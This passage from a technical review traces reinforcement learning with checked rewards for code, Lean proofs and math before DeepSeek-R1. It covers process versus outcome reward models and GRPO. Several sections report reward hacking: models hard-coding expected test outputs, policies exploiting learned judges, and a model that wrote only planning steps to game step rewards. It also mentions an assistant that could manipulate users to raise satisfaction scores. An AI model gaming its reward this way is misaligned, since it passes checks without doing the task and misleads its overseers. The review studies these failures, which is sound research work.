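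CodeRL trained on programs sampled in advance. Liu and colleagues instead had three machines write new programs with the latest version of the model while a fourth machine trained it. With the same simple reward, this raised success from 1.29% to 1.37%, and the finer rewards in the table raised it to 1.45%. More random sampling during training also helped slightly, whereas it had hurt STaR, perhaps because a program is much less likely to pass 20 tests by luck than a guess is to match a multiple-choice answer. But these gaps are around a tenth of a percentage point, so I would not draw strong conclusions from them.

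Gehring and colleagues returned to a mostly binary reward and got a far larger gain. Their model had up to three attempts at each problem. After each attempt, the system ran the program on a few public tests and, if any failed, added the error messages to the conversation. Once the program passed the public tests or the attempts ran out, a separate set of private tests helped decide the reward. They trained the model with PPO and a KL penalty, much as in training from human feedback.

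They also tried the approach of the previous section, fine-tuning the 70B model on its own successful conversations, but its score stayed flat at 27.2%. This was only a single round of filtering, but it is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model something that imitation did not. The model learned partly to use the error messages, since it repaired far fewer programs when the researchers substituted messages from an unrelated problem. Reinforcement learning gave a smaller advantage with a larger budget, raising the score only from 50.3% to 54.5% with 100 responses per problem and ten final submissions.

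The stronger starting model is an obvious explanation for why the gain was larger than in CodeRL, though the benchmarks differ. The model's initial success rate can't be the only reason, because the older Llama 3.0 8B rose from 3.2% to 12.1%.

### Weak tests and DeepSeek's detour through a reward model

A model trained on test results learns to pass tests, which is not quite the same as writing correct programs. In MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, the prompt includes the three tests that decide success. Le and colleagues note, as do Liu and colleagues, that this can encourage a model to hard-code the expected outputs. Gehring and colleagues kept some tests private partly to prevent such copying. But Liu and colleagues warn that a program that passes private tests may still be wrong.

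In June 2024, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a model with 236 billion parameters, using about 40,000 programming and math prompts (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*). Every programming prompt came with tests, so DeepSeek could have rewarded a pass with 1 and a failure with 0. It instead trained a reward model on the test results and used that model's scores. It argued that the raw pass-or-fail results were noisy because some prompts had too few tests to cover the problem. On two in-house sets of problems from the exercise site LeetCode, training with the reward model clearly beat training with the raw results.

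A reward model trained on test results could be more accurate than the results themselves, plausibly because it learns from many problems at once. If a program contains a common bug that its three tests miss, the program earns a reward of 1 from the tests, but a reward model trained on other programs that failed because of the same bug can give it a low score. *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2024) describes a similar choice for a model that writes tests. An automatic analyzer could have scored the outputs directly, but a reward model could also estimate a score for incomplete code on which the analyzer failed.

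Seven months after Coder-V2, R1 used test results directly as the reward. The stated reasons were reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain a reward model. The R1 team knew about Coder-V2's findings, since Qihao Zhu and Dejian Yang, two of Coder-V2's lead authors, were among the three people who led R1's work on code.

I think the two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. A policy can exploit both weak tests and a reward model, but better tests fix the first problem once, before training starts, while a reward model may need retraining whenever the policy finds a new weakness. That burden grows with the length of training, and R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests, but it used the preference reward only in the last 400 steps because, as *DeepSeek-R1* reports, too many steps with it could lead to reward hacking.

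DeepSeek had also worked on the tests. R1's competition problems came with comprehensive hidden tests, and for another part of the training data, the company selected generated tests that caught submissions known to be wrong. Coder-V2 objected to sparse tests, and better tests would address much of that objection. But it is hard to know whether the better tests or the danger of reward hacking mattered more without a comparison that used the same tests and equally long training.

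### Rewarding proofs that Lean accepts

DeepSeek was already using a direct check in August 2024, in a domain where weak tests are not a concern. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, trained a model to write complete proofs in Lean. The model first learned to imitate a large collection of proofs, many of them from expert iteration. Reinforcement learning then worked as follows:

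1. Choose about 4,500 theorems that the model proves on some attempts but not on others, so that the rewards are likely to differ.
2. Have the model write 32 proofs of each theorem.
3. Give a proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not.
4. Update the model with GRPO.

Reinforcement learning added much less than supervised fine-tuning had. On miniF2F, the base model solved 29.7% of the problems within 128 attempts. Fine-tuning raised this to 50.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. On ProofNet, which has undergraduate-level theorems, reinforcement learning raised the score from 15.9% to 18.2%. The gain on miniF2F did not fade with more attempts, as the score rose from 57.4% to 60.2% with 102,400 attempts per problem. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had become more capable. In DeepSeekMath, by contrast, reinforcement learning had mainly made the model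 more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

The prover's reward and algorithm are close to R1-Zero's, and they came five months earlier from some of the same people. Junxiao Song, one of the prover's lead authors, also proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for math tasks, according to R1's list of contributions. By the standard set out earlier, R1 inherited the direct check from previous work at DeepSeek.

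A month before the prover appeared, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the standard of a silver medalist. AlphaProof, which learns to prove theorems in Lean by reinforcement learning, solved three, including the hardest problem of the competition. A separate geometry system solved the fourth.

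Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published AlphaProof's full method in November 2025, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. A system based on Google's Gemini models translated about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by searching for proofs of them. The training set could be this large because Lean can check a proof without a human proof to compare it against, so each problem needed only a statement. According to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score*, AlphaProof also generated many variants of difficult problems and learned from those before answering. The paper came ten months after R1, so in 2024 DeepSeek could be encouraged by AlphaProof's success but could not copy its method in detail.

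### What these systems lacked beside R1

CodeRL and RLTF trained models to write a program directly from a problem, and CodeRL's fine-tuning limited the program to 512 tokens. The model in RLEF revised its work in response to error messages, whereas R1 can question a step without being told that something is wrong.

DeepSeek's prover came closest to a chain of thought. It could write a plan in ordinary language as comments inside the proof, and it solved 51.6% of miniF2F with these comments and 50.5% without them. However, it had learned to do this from comments that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had added to its training examples, and its output during reinforcement learning was limited to 2,048 tokens. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536, and learned to use them without example solutions.

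Most of these systems also handled only one kind of task. Coder-V2 was an exception because it combined programming and mathematics in one reinforcement learning stage, but it used a reward model for code. R1-Zero applied rule-based checks to mathematics, programming and logic in a single training run. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's creators acknowledged its limits even within mathematics, on difficult problems of kinds not found in competitions.

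R1's broader training lacked the certainty of a proof checker. DeepSeek excluded proofs from R1's math data because their correctness is hard to determine, and rewarded correct final answers instead. The model could therefore reason in ordinary language without translating each step into Lean.

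## Rewarding each step or only the final answer

No program can check the steps of reasoning in ordinary language the way Lean checks a formal proof, so rewarding those steps requires a person or a trained model to judge them. By 2024 researchers had good evidence that rewarding steps was worth the effort, some of it from DeepSeek. DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and then dropped them.

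A word problem from GSM8K shows the difference. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? A DeepMind model answered in two steps:

1. Three outings with two masks each make 6 masks a day.
2. Since "there are 2 days in a day", he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks.

The answer, 12, is right, but the second step is nonsense. An outcome reward gives the whole response a 1, and a policy gradient then makes every part of it more probable, including the claim about days. A process reward scores each step separately, here 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so training would reinforce only the first step.

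Step scores usually come from a process reward model, a network that learns to predict whether each step is correct. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is correct. Both are learned models, which R1's reward for mathematics did not use. Most of the early evidence for process rewards comes from comparing one learned model with another, which limits how far it applies to R1.

### DeepMind's comparison on school mathematics

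The mask problem comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first broad comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language. All the models started from one base model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer rested on at least one wrong step. For the second measure, people read 200 correctly answered problems per model.

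For outcome-based training, the model saw five worked examples and then trained on its own correct answers, essentially as in STaR. For process-based training, it imitated GSM8K's human-written solutions, which show every step. Uesato and colleagues also trained outcome and process reward models. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 answers | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
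|---|---|---|---|
| From its own correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| From its own answers that an outcome reward model scored highest | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
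| From human solutions, then its own steps that a process reward model scored highest | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have similar final-answer results, even though the outcome approach needs only one to four tokens of human-written answer per question and the process approach needs hundreds. They differ more in their reasoning, but the exact size of that gap is uncertain. The 19.8% is an average over annotators, and it becomes 7.9% if both annotators must find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough.

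The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally. Training on the answers this model scored highest cut flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

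These results seem to favor a learned judge over the direct check that R1 later used, but the reinforcement learning was expert iteration with at most five rounds, which gave the policy little time to learn to exploit the judge's errors. Training with the process reward model also improved little on training with the answer check. When models that had started from human solutions gave a single answer per problem, their error rates were 34.4% after training with the process reward model, 35.0% with the answer check, and 31.2% with the outcome reward model.

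### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a much clearer advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used models built on the GPT-4 base model and the MATH set of competition problems. People labeled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly gave annotators solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that had a wrong answer, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

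"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its reward models by having each one pick from 1,860 generated solutions to each of 500 problems, then checking the answers in the solutions it picked. The process reward model's picks were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process model's lead grew with the number of candidates.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large process reward model labeled solutions in place of human annotators, and the team trained the small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's team saw a smaller difference because it had far fewer step labels.

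Lightman and colleagues used one fixed model to write all the candidate solutions and left improving it with reinforcement learning to future work. A process reward model has two advantages in selecting solutions that it lacks in training. The correct answer to a new problem is unknown, so the only alternatives are a vote or another learned judge, whereas during training the correct answer is available and checking it takes almost no computation. A fixed model also can't learn to exploit the judge, as a policy in reinforcement learning can. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate these models by their effect on the policy they train.

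### Math-Shepherd's automatic labels

Human labels were expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to do without them. Peiyi Wang did the work as an intern at DeepSeek. The method defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step in question.
2. Have a second model, the completer, finish the solution several times from there (eight times in the main experiments).
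3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Label the step 1 if any continuation is correct and 0 if none is. A softer version uses the share that is correct.

If the first step in the Tyrion problem is "6 masks a day" and six of eight continuations end in 12, the step gets a label of 1, or 0.75 in the softer version. If the first step had instead added 3 and 2 to get 5 masks a day, most continuations would end in 10, and the label would be 0 unless at least one still reached 12.

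The researchers labeled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that the automatic labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations. More continuations made the 0-or-1 labels worse, probably because a bad step then had more chances to lead to the correct answer by luck. The definition can also count an unsound step as good. A step claiming that there are two days in a day would pass because it already ends with the correct answer.

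Unlike Lightman's team, Wang and colleagues used their reward model for reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train a Mistral 7B model already fine-tuned on math problems, giving a reward at the end of each step. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 79.0% and 29.9%.

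Step rewards therefore beat a model trained to judge whole answers. Wang and colleagues derived all their labels from known answers, but they did not try a plain check against those answers as the reward, which is the comparison R1 would have needed.

Before reinforcement learning, using Math-Shepherd to pick answers to MATH problems gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, it gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for the vote. Wang and colleagues think the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

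### Why process rewards looked promising in 2024

A reward for each step gives the model more to learn from. Lightman and colleagues point out that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so learning that another attempt failed adds little information, while the position of the first mistake shows which steps to keep. An answer check gives one number for the whole chain of thought, however long it is, so the advantage of rewarding each step should grow with the length of the response.

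There was also a safety argument for rewarding each step. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant trained to maximize its users' overall satisfaction, which could get more reward by nudging people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action on its merits, the assistant gains nothing from its later influence on them. Lightman and colleagues add that safer methods often reduce performance, which discourages companies from using them, whereas process supervision had improved it. Neither paper tested this outside mathematics and science questions. Uesato and colleagues expected the difference between the two approaches to be larger elsewhere, because bad reasoning rarely helps with a math problem but manipulation can raise a satisfaction score.

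DeepSeek had reasons of its own to expect success. Besides Math-Shepherd, it had published a version of GRPO with step rewards in February 2024.

### DeepSeek's failed trial

A short passage on unsuccessful attempts in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives three objections to process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people don't scale.
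- A learned judge of steps brings the same reward hacking and retraining costs as any other neural reward model.

The second objection applies to the kind of labels that Math-Shepherd introduced. Its first author, Peiyi Wang, later created R1-Zero with Daya Guo, so DeepSeek was familiar with the idea when it rejected it.

Long chains of thought make the first two problems worse. A school-level solution divides easily into lines, but R1 may try an approach, then go back and change it. A wrong step can even be useful if it rules out an approach. Uesato's labels count everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, and Lightman's annotators stopped there, so neither scheme would reward a model for correcting its error. DeepSeek raises a related difficulty with PPO's second network, which has to predict the final reward from a partial response that the model may later contradict.

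DeepSeek did use some learned judges in its reasoning work. It describes language models that compare an answer with a known correct one as a robust defense against reward hacking, at least for answers of a phrase or a sentence. Such a judge only has to decide whether two short answers match. A process reward model has no reference for each step, so it must score the step from what it has learned about good reasoning, which gives the policy far more ways to exploit it.

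The negative result is weak evidence. DeepSeek gives no scores for the trial and does not describe the reward model, its labels or the length of training, so it is unclear which of the three problems was decisive. It says only that the benefits in its experiments were limited compared with the added computation, and that the failure does not mean the approach can't work. It also acknowledges that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which is how several groups used them in trying to reproduce o1.

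R1-Zero's success is better evidence than the failed trial. It shows that a strong base model can learn long reasoning without step rewards, but it does not show that step rewards would not have helped. A higher score on final answers also does not show whether the reasoning is sound, and soundness is where Uesato and colleagues had found the largest difference between rewarding steps and rewarding only final answers.

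### Attempts to make process rewards work

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, described much the same obstacles and a method for avoiding them, PRIME. Their paper came out two weeks after R1, but they had released PRIME's models and data before R1, on 2 January 2025. The method builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which obtained token-by-token scores from a model trained only on whether final answers were right or wrong.

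The judge is a second language model, π_φ, which starts as a copy of the policy. Its score for a token y_t is

r(y_t) = β · log [π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text)]

where π_ref is a fixed reference model. A token scores above zero if the judge finds it more probable than the reference does. The scores of all tokens add up to a score for the whole response, and a standard function turns that total into a predicted probability that the answer is correct. Training adjusts the judge until these predictions fit the results of the answer check.

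In a two-token response with β = 1, the judge might give the first token a probability of 0.6 and the reference 0.3. The token's score is then log 2, or about +0.69. If the probabilities for the second token are 0.1 and 0.4, its score is log ¼, or about −1.39. The second token's score makes the total negative, at −0.69, which corresponds to a one-in-three chance that the answer is correct.

Nobody has to divide the response into steps or label them. The team can also update the judge on every new batch, because the answer check has already graded those responses. PRIME then adds the token scores to the outcome reward.

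Cui and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B after supervised fine-tuning. The model's average over seven math and programming benchmarks started at 28.8%. After 240 training steps, it was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with the answer check alone. PRIME reached the same training reward about 2.5 times as fast. Its benchmark average rose to 43.9% after 592 steps, but the comparison run stopped at 240, so the final advantage is unclear.

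In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) kept a conventional process reward model trained on PRM800K and blamed reward hacking on the way reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Normally, each step gets credit for its own reward and all later ones. Suppose a response has three planning steps that score +1 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −1. The credits are then 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the model learns to plan more and calculate less. In their experiments, the model learned to write only the planning and never solve the problem.

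To fix this, they valued each response by its worst step. All four steps in the example then get −1, much as they would under an answer check. Step rewards used this way performed as well as the answer check with 30% as many training steps, while the usual method of summing them made training collapse almost at once. The best model came from adding checked answers for 10% of the problems.

These results weaken DeepSeek's third objection, since retraining can take few resources and some of the hacking has a fixable cause. But the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and PRIME's longest reported run was 592 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Neither result shows that process rewards would have kept working at R1's scale.

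Later proposals mostly give the answer check priority over step scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares step scores only among responses with the same outcome, so fluent steps can't raise the reward for wrong answers as a group. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise adds step scores to GRPO under the control of a verifier. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step judge brings back the weakness that answer checks had removed, and replaces the judge with checks that a program can run on each step.

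Others doubt that a separate model to judge steps is needed. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on problem solving also teaches a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for accurately predicting whether a solution's outcome was correct, and found that the models also became better at checking the steps. Uesato's outcome reward model had shown a similar effect in 2022.

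## Reinforcement learning on checked math answers in 2024

Like STaR, much of the 2024 work on mathematics rewarded only the final answer, but it used a policy gradient instead of a filter. By March, separate papers had used a plain answer check as the reward, introduced GRPO, and trained models without example solutions to imitate. R1-Zero later combined all three. The 2024 models became more accurate, some by more than ten points, but their solutions stayed short.

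### What a policy gradient adds to filtering

STaR's filter approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0. A full policy-gradient method adds fresh samples, a baseline and, in most work on language models, a KL penalty.

When a model trains on solutions it wrote in advance, as in ReST-EM, those solutions become less representative of what it would write as training continues. A policy-gradient method avoids this by training briefly on a small batch and then writing new solutions with the updated model. Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2024) tested the difference in *DeepSeekMath*, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared filtering a single set of solutions written before training with filtering fresh solutions written during training. The two did about equally well early on, when the updated model still resembled the original, but fresh solutions gave clearly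 better results later in training.

A baseline b is an estimate of the reward to expect on a question, such as the average reward in the earlier example with eight responses. Weighting each response by its advantage, r − b, makes wrong answers count against the model. As long as b does not depend on the response, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

E[b · ∇log π(y | x)] = b · Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

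The benefit is that a good baseline makes the estimate from a handful of responses less noisy.

The KL penalty limits drift, as STaR did by restarting from the original network in every round. A policy gradient method builds each update on the previous one, often for thousands of updates, so a bad update can affect all later samples.

### PPO with a plain answer check

In January 2024, Luong, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance published *ReFT*, which combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on checked answers. They first fine-tuned a model for a few passes over math questions with solutions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then trained it with PPO, using only the questions and their final answers. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong number earned 0.1, and a response without a readable number earned 0. They noted that the known answers made a reward model unnecessary. A year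 later, DeepSeek also chose not to use one for R1's mathematics.

PPO uses the predictions of a second network, the value network, as its baseline. In ReFT, this network shared all but its last layer with the policy, which saved memory.

The models wrote their reasoning either in words or as a Python program whose output was the answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for two models with about 7 billion parameters.

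| Training | Galactica, words | Galactica, program | CodeLLAMA, words | CodeLLAMA, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.7% | 58.8% | 43.6% | 63.7% |
| Filtering, one set of samples | 42.6% | 60.7% | 45.1% | 68.0% |
| Filtering, fresh samples | 47.8% | 62.9% | 44.7% | 67.9% |
| ReFT | 48.1% | 68.9% | 53.3% | 75.3% |

All four methods used the same training questions. Luong and colleagues attribute ReFT's lead over filtering with fresh samples partly to learning from wrong answers, which filtering discards. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate this effect, because ReFT also had a KL penalty and the filtering version kept training on the example solutions alongside the model's own. When Galactica wrote its solutions in words, the lead was only 0.3 points.

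When the researchers set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, accuracy fell to 0%. Removing the 0.1 reward for a readable number lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

ReFT did badly on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. One asks for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. The model calculated 172, which was not among the five options, then chose C, the correct answer, 198. The check gave this response full reward. With reasoning in words, ReFT barely beat supervised fine-tuning with Galactica (both scores round to 58.1%), and on both models it either trailed one-time filtering or led it by less than half a point. When the researchers removed the options and asked for the number itself, ReFT led on both models again. DeepSeek nevertheless included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions in R1's training data, most likely because they were easy to check.

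Luong and colleagues listed a version without the initial fine-tuning as future work. By March 2024, Havrilla, Du and colleagues had tried something close to that in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. Working mainly at Meta, they compared PPO with expert iteration on Llama 2 models, again rewarding correct final answers. For PPO, the model wrote four solutions per question at a time. For expert iteration, it wrote 96 per question in each round, and the researchers retrained the original model on the correct solutions, with duplicates removed.

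| Training, tested on GSM8K | One answer, 7B | One answer, 13B | Any of 96 correct, 7B | Any of 96 correct, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example solutions | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| The same, with expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| The same, with PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| Two examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 22% | 27% |
| The same, with expert iteration | 31% | 40% | 45% | 83% |
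| The same, with PPO | 32% | 41% | 50% | 83% |

The last row matters most for the history of R1-Zero. PPO with an answer check took a 13B model from 3% to 41% without first fine-tuning it on solutions, ten months before DeepSeek did the same at a much larger scale. It's unclear whether the 13B model was a true base model, though. Havrilla and colleagues call it pretrained, but they also write that all their experiments used instruction-tuned Llama 2 models. Their prompt also included two worked examples, while R1-Zero's described only the format.

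Expert iteration beat PPO after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the two roughly tied on GSM8K, and expert iteration did clearly better on SVAMP, an easier set of word problems (69% against 51% for the 13B model). Expert iteration used about ten times as many solutions in the fine-tuned setting, but both methods took around a day because PPO needed more memory and generated text more slowly. By contrast, *Agent Q* (2024), on training agents to act on the web, describes filtering methods as tending to fall behind standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning. The literature in the spring of 2024 did not clearly favor either method.

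Havrilla and colleagues also made a comparison that was missing from the work on process rewards. They ran PPO on grade-school math problems with a plain check of the answer and with an outcome reward model, and the reward model offered little advantage. After fine-tuning, it raised the 7B model's score by two points and left the 13B model's unchanged. Without fine-tuning, it lowered both models' scores by three points. Extra rewards for matching the steps of a reference solution also lowered scores slightly.

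The related-work section of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions neither of these papers and describes few studies as having used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. However, the plain check on math answers had been public for a year when R1 came out.

### How GRPO works

PPO's value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict the reward at every token when only the finished response gets one. DeepSeek's answer in February 2024 was to drop the network and estimate the baseline from other responses to the same question. One round of GRPO runs as follows:

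1. Take a question x and have the current policy write G responses, y_1 to y_G. DeepSeekMath used 64.
2. Give each response a reward, r_1 to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the average.
4. Assign the result to every token of that response as its advantage.
5. Update the policy, with a limit on the size of the change and a KL penalty.

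Step 3 is the formula

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the group is the four earlier answers to the question about primes, which ended in 77, 78, 75 and 58. A plain answer check gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. STaR would have given the four answers weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

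As before, a group whose rewards are all equal teaches the model nothing, however long the responses are.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. GRPO multiplies the plain policy gradient for the question by the inverse of that standard deviation, which is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 4.6 when it succeeds 5% of the time. GRPO therefore gives hard questions more weight than a method that maximizes average accuracy. It also gives more weight to questions the model almost always solves, which is harder to justify.

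The full objective that training maximizes is

J = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t ( min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D ) ]

The outer sum runs over the responses and the inner one over the tokens of each response, and |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. For each token, ρ is its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The "clip" function, which comes from PPO, keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if ε is 0.2 and a token in a good response had a probability of 0.50, raising that probability above 0.60 before the next batch of samples does not increase the objective any further. If the same token were in a bad response, the limit would be 0.40, and lowering the probability past it would have no added benefit.

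DeepSeekMath made only one update per batch, so the policy being updated was the same one that had generated the responses. ρ was therefore 1 and clipping had no effect. Apart from the KL term, each token's weight was its response's advantage divided by the response's length. For the same advantage, each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens was penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens.

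The last term, D, estimates the KL divergence. If q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, then

D = q − log q − 1

This penalty is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token instead, which later became important for long responses.

### DeepSeekMath's results and its learned reward

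GRPO was the last of three training stages. DeepSeek first continued training a 7B code model on a data mixture, much of it from a 120-billion-token collection of mathematical web text. The resulting base model solved 64.2% of GSM8K and 36.2% of MATH with worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 776,000 examples raised these scores to 82.9% and 46.8%. GRPO on about 144,000 of the same questions then raised them to 88.2% and 51.7%. The model also improved on problems outside the reinforcement learning data, for example from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese set of school math problems.

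These gains came from training with a reward model. Shao and colleagues list the reward for filtering as "Rule", meaning an answer check, and the reward for GRPO as "Model". They built the reward model's training data with the Math-Shepherd method, and the labels ultimately came from checking answers. The checks therefore affected the reward only indirectly, through a model that could score any particular response incorrectly.

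DeepSeekMath used GRPO, the algorithm later used to train R1, but took its rewards from a reward model. ReFT rewarded checked answers, as R1 did, but with a different algorithm. In August 2024, DeepSeek's prover combined GRPO with a direct check, but for Lean proofs. Training R1 on mathematics required only a small engineering change from DeepSeekMath, because replacing the reward model with an answer check takes very little code. In early 2024, though, DeepSeek's researchers planned to improve rewards by making reward models generalize better, reflect their uncertainty and judge steps more accurately.

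Some of their experiments supported those plans. On the 1.3B model, GRPO with step rewards beat GRPO with a single reward per response. In the step version, a token's advantage was the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues later blamed this kind of summing for reward hacking. Both versions beat filtering with fresh samples, which Shao and colleagues credit to GRPO's ability to reward and penalize responses by different amounts. But the methods also judged responses differently in this comparison, since GRPO used the reward model and filtering used the answer check.

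DeepSeek also saw that a fixed reward model might become inadequate as the policy improved. In an iterative version, it kept retraining the reward model on new responses from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data. This raised accuracy significantly, mostly in the first round. DeepSeek had therefore already retrained a reward model repeatedly when it later cited the burden of doing so as a reason to avoid reward models in R1.

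Alibaba's Qwen team combined a reward model's score with an answer check in a single formula for the models in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), published in September. In GRPO, a mixed reward helps when every answer in a group is wrong, because the reward model can still rank the responses while the check alone would give no training signal. But the policy can also learn to exploit the reward model. Each generation of Qwen's models helped train the next by generating new pretraining text and serving as the basis for a stronger reward model. The 72B base model reached 66.8% on MATH, 15.7 points above the general Qwen2 model of the same size. That gain was about three times what GRPO had added to DeepSeekMath, and it came before any reinforcement learning on the new model. After a year of such improvements, later reinforcement learning could start from much better models.

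### More reliable answers, but few newly solvable problems

Shao and colleagues then sampled many answers to each problem to see what reinforcement learning had changed. GRPO raised majority-vote accuracy but left pass@k about the same.

Suppose the fine-tuned model answers the primes question ten times, giving the correct answer, 77, three times and 75 four times. The vote picks 75, but the problem still counts as solved under pass@10 because at least one attempt was right. If training raises the number of correct attempts to six, the vote picks 77 and a single attempt is twice as likely to be right, but pass@10 stays the same. Shao and colleagues concluded from this pattern that the gain did not come from improved fundamental capabilities.

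Havrilla and colleagues reached much the same view a month later with PPO and expert iteration. Their fine-tuned 7B model found at least one correct answer in 96 attempts on 72% of problems, compared with 77% or 80% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model had lost variety through long training on a fixed set of solutions, and most of the apparent gain came from avoiding that loss. After half as much fine-tuning, the model already solved 76% of problems within 96 attempts, although its single-answer accuracy was lower, at 36%.

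Both groups blamed a lack of exploration, meaning that the models rarely tried anything unlike what they had already learned. Shao and colleagues suspected their own setup, which used only questions from the fine-tuning stage and a simple sampling method. Havrilla and colleagues found that varied sampling from the model without fine-tuning often made training collapse, so they lowered the temperature to 0.2, which made the attempts more alike. They considered better exploration fundamental to further progress. Researchers later disagreed about whether R1's training escaped this pattern.

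### Whether the value network was worth keeping

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, which seems wasteful. If a solution has one clever step and ten routine ones, the clever step should get more credit. A value network is supposed to make this possible by showing where the expected reward rises or falls.

In October 2024, *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) found that such networks did this badly. They were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in a solution.

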